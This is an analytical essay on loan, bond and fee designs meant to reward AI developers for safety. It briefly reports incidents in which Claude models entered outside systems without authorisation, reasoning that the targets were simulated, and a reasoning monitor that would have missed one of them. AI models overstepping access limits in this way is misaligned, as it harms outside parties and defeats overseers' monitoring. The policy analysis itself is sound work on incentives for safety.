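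Developers use their newest models internally first, often for research, so the most capable system in a company may be one that no customer has seen. A contract should cover every model that the borrower or any company it controls trains, from the start of training and wherever the model runs. If the contract covered only the borrower's own models, a developer could move its riskiest work to a subsidiary.

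Evaluators can assess a company's internal use of AI, at least if the company cooperates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The trial covered only a month, much less than the term of a loan, and depended on the companies agreeing to take part. A lender could require a borrower to take part in such assessments as a condition of the loan.

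### A reason not to look

Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed and found the fourth incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident as serious.

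Suppose Anthropic had owed its lenders $25 million for each incident. The first disclosure, which covered three incidents, would have cost it $75 million, and the second search could only have increased that amount. The company could have avoided paying more without lying, by not running the second search and truthfully reporting that it knew of three incidents.

A single penalty for one or more incidents would remove this problem, because the fourth incident would cost nothing extra. But it would also remove any incentive to prevent incidents after the first, and a company that had not yet found an incident would risk losing $25 million by looking for one.

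The penalty could also influence how a company explains an incident. In July Anthropic described the three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation. In September it revised this view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. If a loan contract had penalised only incidents caused by the model's own misbehaviour, Anthropic would have owed nothing under the first explanation and $75 million under the second. Anthropic published its revision when no loan depended on it. It might have done so even with the penalty at stake, but a lender shouldn't design a contract that relies on the borrower's integrity to this extent.

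One remedy is to charge less for incidents that the developer reports itself. A borrower that cares only about money will report an incident if

penalty for reporting ≤ chance that outsiders discover it × penalty for concealing it

If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in five, and the penalty for concealment is $25 million, the penalty for reporting can be at most $5 million before concealment has the lower expected penalty. That lower reporting penalty weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. If the penalty applies only once, halving the risk of an incident would now save an honest developer less than $900,000 in expectation over five years. The lender could restore the deterrent by raising both penalties fivefold, to $25 million and $125 million, but developers might not agree to those terms.

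Better detection is more promising. If outsiders found four in five hidden incidents, the penalty for reporting could be $20 million. The contract could require the developer to run regular searches of a set size and let an independent reviewer choose some of the transcripts. The reviewer would need to be careful with automatic tools. Anthropic tested one kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

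### When investors lose their principal

An ordinary loan is very unlikely to carry a $580 million penalty, but AI catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds can put that much at stake because investors lose their principal if a disaster occurs.

| Contract | Who loses money when the incident happens | Who receives it | What rewards the developer for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan with a step-up | The developer | The lender | It avoids the extra interest |
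| AI catastrophe bond | The investors | Those with claims for the damage | It pays a lower coupon if an independent index rates it as safer |
| AI risk bond | The investors | The victims | It pays a lower yield if investors expect less harm |

With a step-up, the lender earns more after an accident, so it has no reason to prevent one unless it fears that the developer will not repay. Investors in a catastrophe bond could lose their whole investment, so they have a strong reason to examine the risk before buying. A step-up makes the developer pay more interest after an accident, while a catastrophe bond covers part of the cost. The bond therefore gives the developer less reason to hide a covered accident, but also less reason to avoid one, which is the usual problem with insurance.

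The coupon has to make up for this. AI Frontiers sets it as follows:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

The expected loss is the share of their money that investors expect to lose in an average year. The risk multiple is the return they charge for bearing that risk, divided by the expected loss. For catastrophe bonds, it has historically been about two to five. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of four to six, because AI risk is new and hard to estimate.

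At a multiple of four, a developer with $100 million of cover pays 10%, or $10 million a year. If it halved the risk and investors recognised this, the expected loss would fall to 1% and the coupon to 5%. The developer would save $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, nearly six times the saving from the $25 million penalty. The incentive is stronger because investors charge so much for each unit of risk, and because the developer saves money every year, whether or not a disaster occurs.

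But investors have to recognise the improvement. Five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of it, so they would have to rely on the safety index, which would itself be based on test scores and audits of procedures. Catastrophe bonds increase the financial reward for a good safety assessment, and therefore for looking safe, without making the assessment any more accurate.

The AI risk bond comes with a mathematical model of how investors would set the price. A simplified version, for investors who do not mind risk, is

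R = r / (1 − p)

where R is what the bond repays per dollar if nothing goes wrong, r is what a safe investment repays, and p is the chance of a disaster as investors see it. If a safe investment repays $1.05 and investors put the chance at 2%, the bond must repay about $1.071. If they put it at 1%, about $1.061 is enough. The model assumes that investors dislike risk, so they would ask for more than this.

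In the model, a developer pays less if investors expect its AI to do more good and less harm on average. It also pays less if investors are more certain about the outcome, because extreme results seem less likely, provided that they expect an outcome better than the level that triggers a loss. The bond's designers conclude that disclosure alone can lower a developer's costs, which is true in the model, where disclosure narrows the range of outcomes without making investors more pessimistic. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 could easily have made them more pessimistic. Investors also price the danger they perceive, which may be quite different from the real danger.

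Both kinds of bond need a trigger, a precise definition of the event that costs investors their money. The AI risk bond proposal deliberately omits a list of suitable events, because nobody can foresee everything an AI system might do and a fixed list would soon be out of date. Each developer would define its own trigger, and investors would supposedly demand a higher yield if the definition were too narrow.

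Investors would have no financial reason to object to a narrow trigger. They lose money only if the trigger is met, so a narrow one makes the bond safer for them. In the bond's mathematical model, a trigger that requires greater harm lowers the chance of a loss and hence the yield. A developer could choose an event that will almost certainly never happen, pay a low yield and advertise that yield as proof of its safety. Auditors who rate the trigger might object, and a regulator could require a minimum standard.

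Of the three kinds of trigger AI Frontiers discusses, damages awarded by a court are the most accurate measure, but victims might wait years for the money. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some limit, allows a quick payment but may not amount to a disaster. If the event were a model's unauthorised entry into an outside system, all four of Anthropic's incidents would have met the definition. A trigger based on court damages would have covered them only if a victim had sued and won.

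The third option is a trigger based on total AI losses across the industry. This avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive to improve safety. If five developers have equal expected losses and one halves its own, the total falls by only a tenth. AI Frontiers suggests that the safety index could restore some of that incentive through the coupon. It also suggests that a bond might combine triggers, with a technical failure moving the money into escrow and a court later deciding whether to release it. This would protect investors from false alarms, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

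Investors may also dislike the timing of the losses. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to them partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably bring down AI shares on the same day. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might be, but investors could also stay away because they didn't trust the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

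## Combining earmarked money with outcome-linked pricing

An earmark does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and a safety-linked interest rate gives the developer a reason to hide failures. One contract could combine the two. In theory, this is the best design when faking results is possible but costly. A few climate deals come close to this design.

### Verbund's bond

The Austrian utility Verbund issued a €500 million, 20-year bond in April 2021 at 0.9% interest. According to Verbund's *Green Bond Impact Report 2025* (2026), the company earmarked the money for a hydropower plant in Germany and two grid projects in Austria. It also promised that the whole group would add 2,000 megawatts of renewable generating capacity by the end of 2032, along with 12,000 megavolt-amperes of transformer capacity to bring renewable power onto the grid. If it misses either target, the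 interest rate rises by 0.25 percentage points until 2041. That would cost Verbund €1.25 million a year for up to eight years, compared with the roughly €6.8 billion it plans to invest between 2026 and 2028.

Verbund has kept the spending promise. All three projects are running, and ISS-Corporate's *Report Review VERBUND Green Bond Impact Report 2025* (2026) found that the company had allocated €489.7 million of a planned €491.9 million. By the end of 2025, with seven years left, Verbund had reached 61% of the generation target and 75% of the transformer target, so it will probably never pay the step-up.

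The two promises overlap substantially. The funded grid projects alone supplied about 2,080 MVA, or 17% of the transformer target. In theory, adding a payment for results rewards effort that an earmark cannot specify, but Verbund's targets mostly reward building things, which an earmark can already specify. The targets do extend the promise from three projects to the whole group. Verbund calls both targets very ambitious, while ISS-Corporate rates the generation target as only in line with those of Verbund's peers.

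Even transformer capacity is hard to count. Verbund's total includes 1,863 MVA of reserve capacity that it had bought but not connected to the grid. Without the reserves, its progress would be about 60% instead of 75%, assuming the 2020 starting figure included no reserves.

One term well worth copying is that the interest rate also rises if the auditor cannot confirm the results or Verbund does not publish them, so the company gains nothing by staying silent. But the prospectus, Verbund's *Green and Sustainability-Linked Notes due 1 April 2041* (2021), warns investors that misusing the money, missing a target and failing to report are not events of default. Investors can demand early repayment if control of Verbund changes and its credit rating is too low, but not if Verbund uses their money for another purpose.

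### Bonds that finance sustainability-linked loans

Banks also combine the two forms by selling a bond and earmarking the proceeds for a portfolio of sustainability-linked loans, as set out in ICMA's *Guidelines for Sustainability-Linked Loans financing Bonds* (2024). The bank tracks which loans the bond funds but doesn't have to track what the borrowers buy. The Nordic bank Nordea began selling such bonds in September 2022, before the guidelines existed, and later raised €1 billion in a single sale, according to Euromoney's *Could SLLBs fix sustainability-linked lending's problems?* The Nordic Investment Bank, a public lender, has since raised 1.75 billion Swedish kronor under the guidelines, according to ArcticToday's *NIB issues inaugural Sustainability-Linked Loans financing Bond (SLLB) as first SSA issuer*.

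In their summary for ECGI, Barbalau and Zeni count these bonds as combined contracts. That seems generous, because no borrower makes both promises. The bank promises bondholders that it will fund certain loans, and the companies promise the bank certain results. If a company keeps missing its targets, the bank may remove the loan from the portfolio under its own rules, but the company keeps the money. ICMA also warns banks not to claim their borrowers' improvements as their own impact.

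The selection problem in the loans also affects the portfolio. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026) found that banks give these loans disproportionately to companies whose credit was already strong, and that this largely explains why the borrowers default less often. There are also so few frontier AI developers that investors in a portfolio of loans to them could probably guess which one had missed its target.

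### Why combined contracts are rare

A borrower that combines earmarking with outcome-linked pricing has to negotiate, monitor and report on two sets of terms. GlobalCapital's *Green SLBs* reports that when Verbund marketed its bond, people privy to the discussions claimed that half the time went on explaining the structure. Investors eventually ordered several times the amount on offer. Verbund still has to account for the projects and have an auditor check both indicators every year, though the possible penalty is only €1.25 million a year.

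Ordinary sustainability-linked loans already have this imbalance. Slaughter and May's *FCA publishes letter on sustainability-linked loan market* (2025), about a letter from the UK's financial regulator, describes borrowers weighing tiny changes in their loan margins against the embarrassment of disclosing a missed target. The regulator noted that the cost of reporting systems, advice and outside checks can keep smaller companies out of the market.

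Verbund has gone back to making the two promises separately. Its €1 billion credit facility from 2023 links the margin to similar targets, while its 2024 bond is a plain green bond. Verbund's *Green Financing Framework* (2026) follows only the Green Bond Principles, and Verbund has since sold a €700 million European Green Bond.

An AI developer could copy this arrangement by issuing an earmarked bond to investors and taking a safety-linked credit line from its banks. Each contract would be simpler, but the developer could drop the safety-linked pricing without changing the bond. In April 2026, Ford removed sustainability-linked pricing from $18 billion of credit facilities, according to LMA's *Global Sustainable Finance* (2026).

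### Trout's fee for training runs

A government could impose both earmarking and outcome-linked pricing without a lender. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that an AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, so the threat of damages afterwards does too little to encourage care. Trout proposes that the government cover such disasters and charge a fee in advance for each training run above a set level of computing power. The fee would be priced by risk, and some of the revenue would help fund safety research. A developer could not avoid the fee by borrowing elsewhere or repaying early.

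The government would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do, but it would get the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. This uses what developers know without making them reveal technical secrets. The obvious danger is that they understate the risk to lower their fees, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how other people will answer. In simplified form, an answer then scores

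log(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of experts put the chance of some disaster above 1% and the other 70% gave a lower figure, but respondents had predicted a split of 20% to 80%. The higher answer scores about 0.41 and the lower one scores −0.13. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted. An expert who believes that enough of the others are honest therefore does best by answering honestly.

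A developer might still give up the survey payment to save on its fee. Trout suggests much larger payments, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Leaving them out stops a developer from lowering its fee by lying, but it can still raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating. Trout therefore wants independent experts to form the vast majority of respondents, with heavy fines for collusion. Developers also would not be allowed to run their own surveys of experts just beforehand, because respondents would then predict the answers from those results instead of from their private knowledge.

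The design may not reward careful developers as much as Trout intends. He criticises the old American fees for nuclear plants, which depended on maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully. But he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample question specifies only how much of it was used to train a model. Unless the experts also assess each developer's precautions, a careful and a careless company would pay the same fee for models trained with the same computing power.

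The research half addresses a different problem, which is that each developer would like its competitors to pay for research that helps them all. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions under a rule called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The rule favours research that several companies find useful over one company's product work. It also gives a single developer a reason to pose as four, or to trade contributions with competitors, so Trout acknowledges that it needs defences against fraud and collusion. With so few frontier developers, collusion would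 be fairly easy to organise.

### An illustrative contract for $1 billion

Suppose a developer that already spends $300 million a year on safety research borrows $1 billion for five years at 5%. A combined contract could have these clauses:

- The developer spends at least $500 million a year on safety research, or a fixed share of its research budget if that is higher. An auditor checks the spending against definitions and chip prices agreed before signing. The developer pays any shortfall to an outside research fund.
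- Outside evaluators complete an agreed set of tests before the developer releases a model or uses it widely inside the company. If the developer skips this step, its interest rate rises to 5.5% for a year, which costs $5 million.
- The developer pays $5 million for each serious incident that it reports within 30 days of discovering it, and $50 million for each one that it conceals.

| Clause | Gaming it blocks | Gaming it leaves open |
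|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Assigning the loan to research already in the budget | Relabelling that the auditor misses, and research that achieves nothing |
| Evaluation before release | Improving a score by training the model to recognise tests, since the score does not affect the rate | Releasing a model that did badly, restricting the evaluators' access, or calling a new model an update |
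| Incident penalties | Hiding a known incident, if outsiders would find more than one hidden incident in ten | Not looking for incidents, or disputing what counts as one |

The evaluation clause pays the developer for completing a procedure, so only the incident clause depends on actual harm, and the incentive it creates is weak. Halving a risk of one serious incident per decade would save the developer only $1.25 million in expected penalties over the whole loan.

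The clauses can offset some of each other's weaknesses. The cost of regular incident searches can count towards the spending floor, and the evaluators can help the auditor spot relabelled product work. A missing or unverified report should count as a failure, as it does in Verbund's bond. The contract could also require an independent trustee to approve any change to the safety terms, to prevent a quiet amendment like Ford's.

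The bigger difficulty is persuading a developer to sign. If the floor works as intended, it costs the developer an extra $200 million a year, while the interest on the loan is only $50 million. Even an interest-free loan would not compensate a developer that cared only about money, unless the research was worth at least $150 million a year to it. A discount of two percentage points would pay for about $20 million a year of research that has no commercial value to the developer. The full contract would appeal mainly to developers that already want to spend more and to make it hard for their successors to cut the budget.

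### Which borrowers could use it

A developer that borrows in its own name could sign the whole contract. If it has a credit line but does not draw on it, there would be no money to earmark and no interest to raise, though the fixed incident penalties would still work.

A parent company could also sign all of it, but the floor would have to cover the AI business specifically. Otherwise SpaceX, for example, might count rocket safety research toward the floor.

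A company that only owns chips or buildings can use only the earmark. It could promise to buy chips and reserve some for safety research, provided the developer's lease contained the same condition. Outcome-linked pricing would work only if the developer guaranteed the penalties, and many developers would be reluctant to take on penalties for another company's loan.

### Rewarding executives instead

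The $5 million penalty for skipping an evaluation equals about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be a large sum for most executives. A lender might therefore keep the spending floor, charge a fixed interest rate, and have the developer tie its executives' bonuses to completed evaluations.

This can work in the model by Adachi-Sato and Osano as long as the owner can commit to the pay terms when it borrows. In an extension where the owner and manager can later agree to change the pay, the owner and the lender do best to settle the pay and the debt together at the start, on terms that nobody will want to reopen. A fixed interest rate is then enough, even for a privately negotiated loan. A lender to an AI developer should similarly insist on seeing the bonus terms before it lends.

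The model fits AI less well in other ways. It assumes that the same effort by managers both raises revenue and reduces harm. This is plausible for a monitoring system that catches faults customers would notice, but delaying a dangerous AI system reduces harm while also lowering revenue. The model also assumes that the owner and the manager are separate. Anthropic's founders help run the company and control just over half the votes on most matters, so a pay contract would partly be a contract with themselves.

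Gains on shares could also easily outweigh the bonus. An executive with $1 billion of stock gains $10 million if an early release raises the share price by 1%, twice as much as a $5 million bonus for waiting.

### When a penalty becomes a price

Charging people for breaking a promise may make them feel free to break it. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the classic evidence, from a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who were at least ten minutes late.

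The six centres that introduced the fine averaged 8 late arrivals a week before it and about 16 while it was in force. The average did not fall after they abolished the fine in week 17, and it was about 19 over the last four weeks. The four centres without a fine showed no such increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the parents' contract had never specified a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious if they were late too often. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

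The Haifa result may not be general. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, turned the study into an online survey and found that fines reduced how late people expected to be. Survey predictions are weaker evidence than what parents did over 20 weeks, but they are a reason for caution about generalizing. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought that a very large fine might well stop parents from being late.

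The explanation still applies fairly well to debt. A developer that releases an untested model today faces uncertain consequences from regulators, customers and its own staff. A contract that charges $5 million for the release could make the decision look like a routine expense, especially if the contract also rules out anything worse, as Verbund's prospectus does. If the Haifa pattern held, the developer might remain more willing to skip tests even after repaying the loan. The lender can reduce this risk by stating in the contract that payment does not excuse the breach, and by requiring the developer to disclose the breach publicly.

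### A higher rate or a default

The alternative is a hard covenant, under which skipping the evaluation is a default and the lender can demand immediate repayment of the whole $1 billion. A hard covenant is easiest to justify when breaking the promise is very profitable. Suppose the tests would delay a release by two weeks, and each day of delay costs the developer $10 million in profit. Skipping them would earn the developer $140 million and add $5 million in interest. The developer would willingly pay the step-up, but it might not risk a default.

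Default is a weaker threat than it looks against a company with as much cash as Anthropic, which could repay the $1 billion. Anthropic's main risk would be cross-defaults on its other debts, so it would probably refuse to sign the covenant. The lender may not want to enforce the covenant either. If the developer is paying its interest on time, a bank will often prefer to waive the breach for a fee. The penalty is then a price again, which the two sides negotiate in private.

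A rate change applies automatically, so it doesn't depend on the lender's willingness to act. It also suits ambiguous results better than a default does. If two evaluators disagree about whether the tests were complete, the developer and the lender can argue over $5 million without putting the company at risk. A developer would also have a much stronger reason to hide an accident if it could lead to a default.

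The lender can therefore choose a remedy to fit each promise. Incidents depend partly on luck, so a fixed penalty suits them better than a default. A default seems fair if the developer knowingly releases a model without the agreed tests or knowingly conceals an incident, because those are its own choices. Allowing 30 days to withdraw the model and finish the tests would protect a developer that had made an honest mistake. If the developer still refused to accept a default clause, the lender could ask for a lump sum of $150 million for each untested release, slightly more than the developer gains in the example. But the lender would have to estimate that gain in advance, and the developer knows far more about what two weeks are worth.
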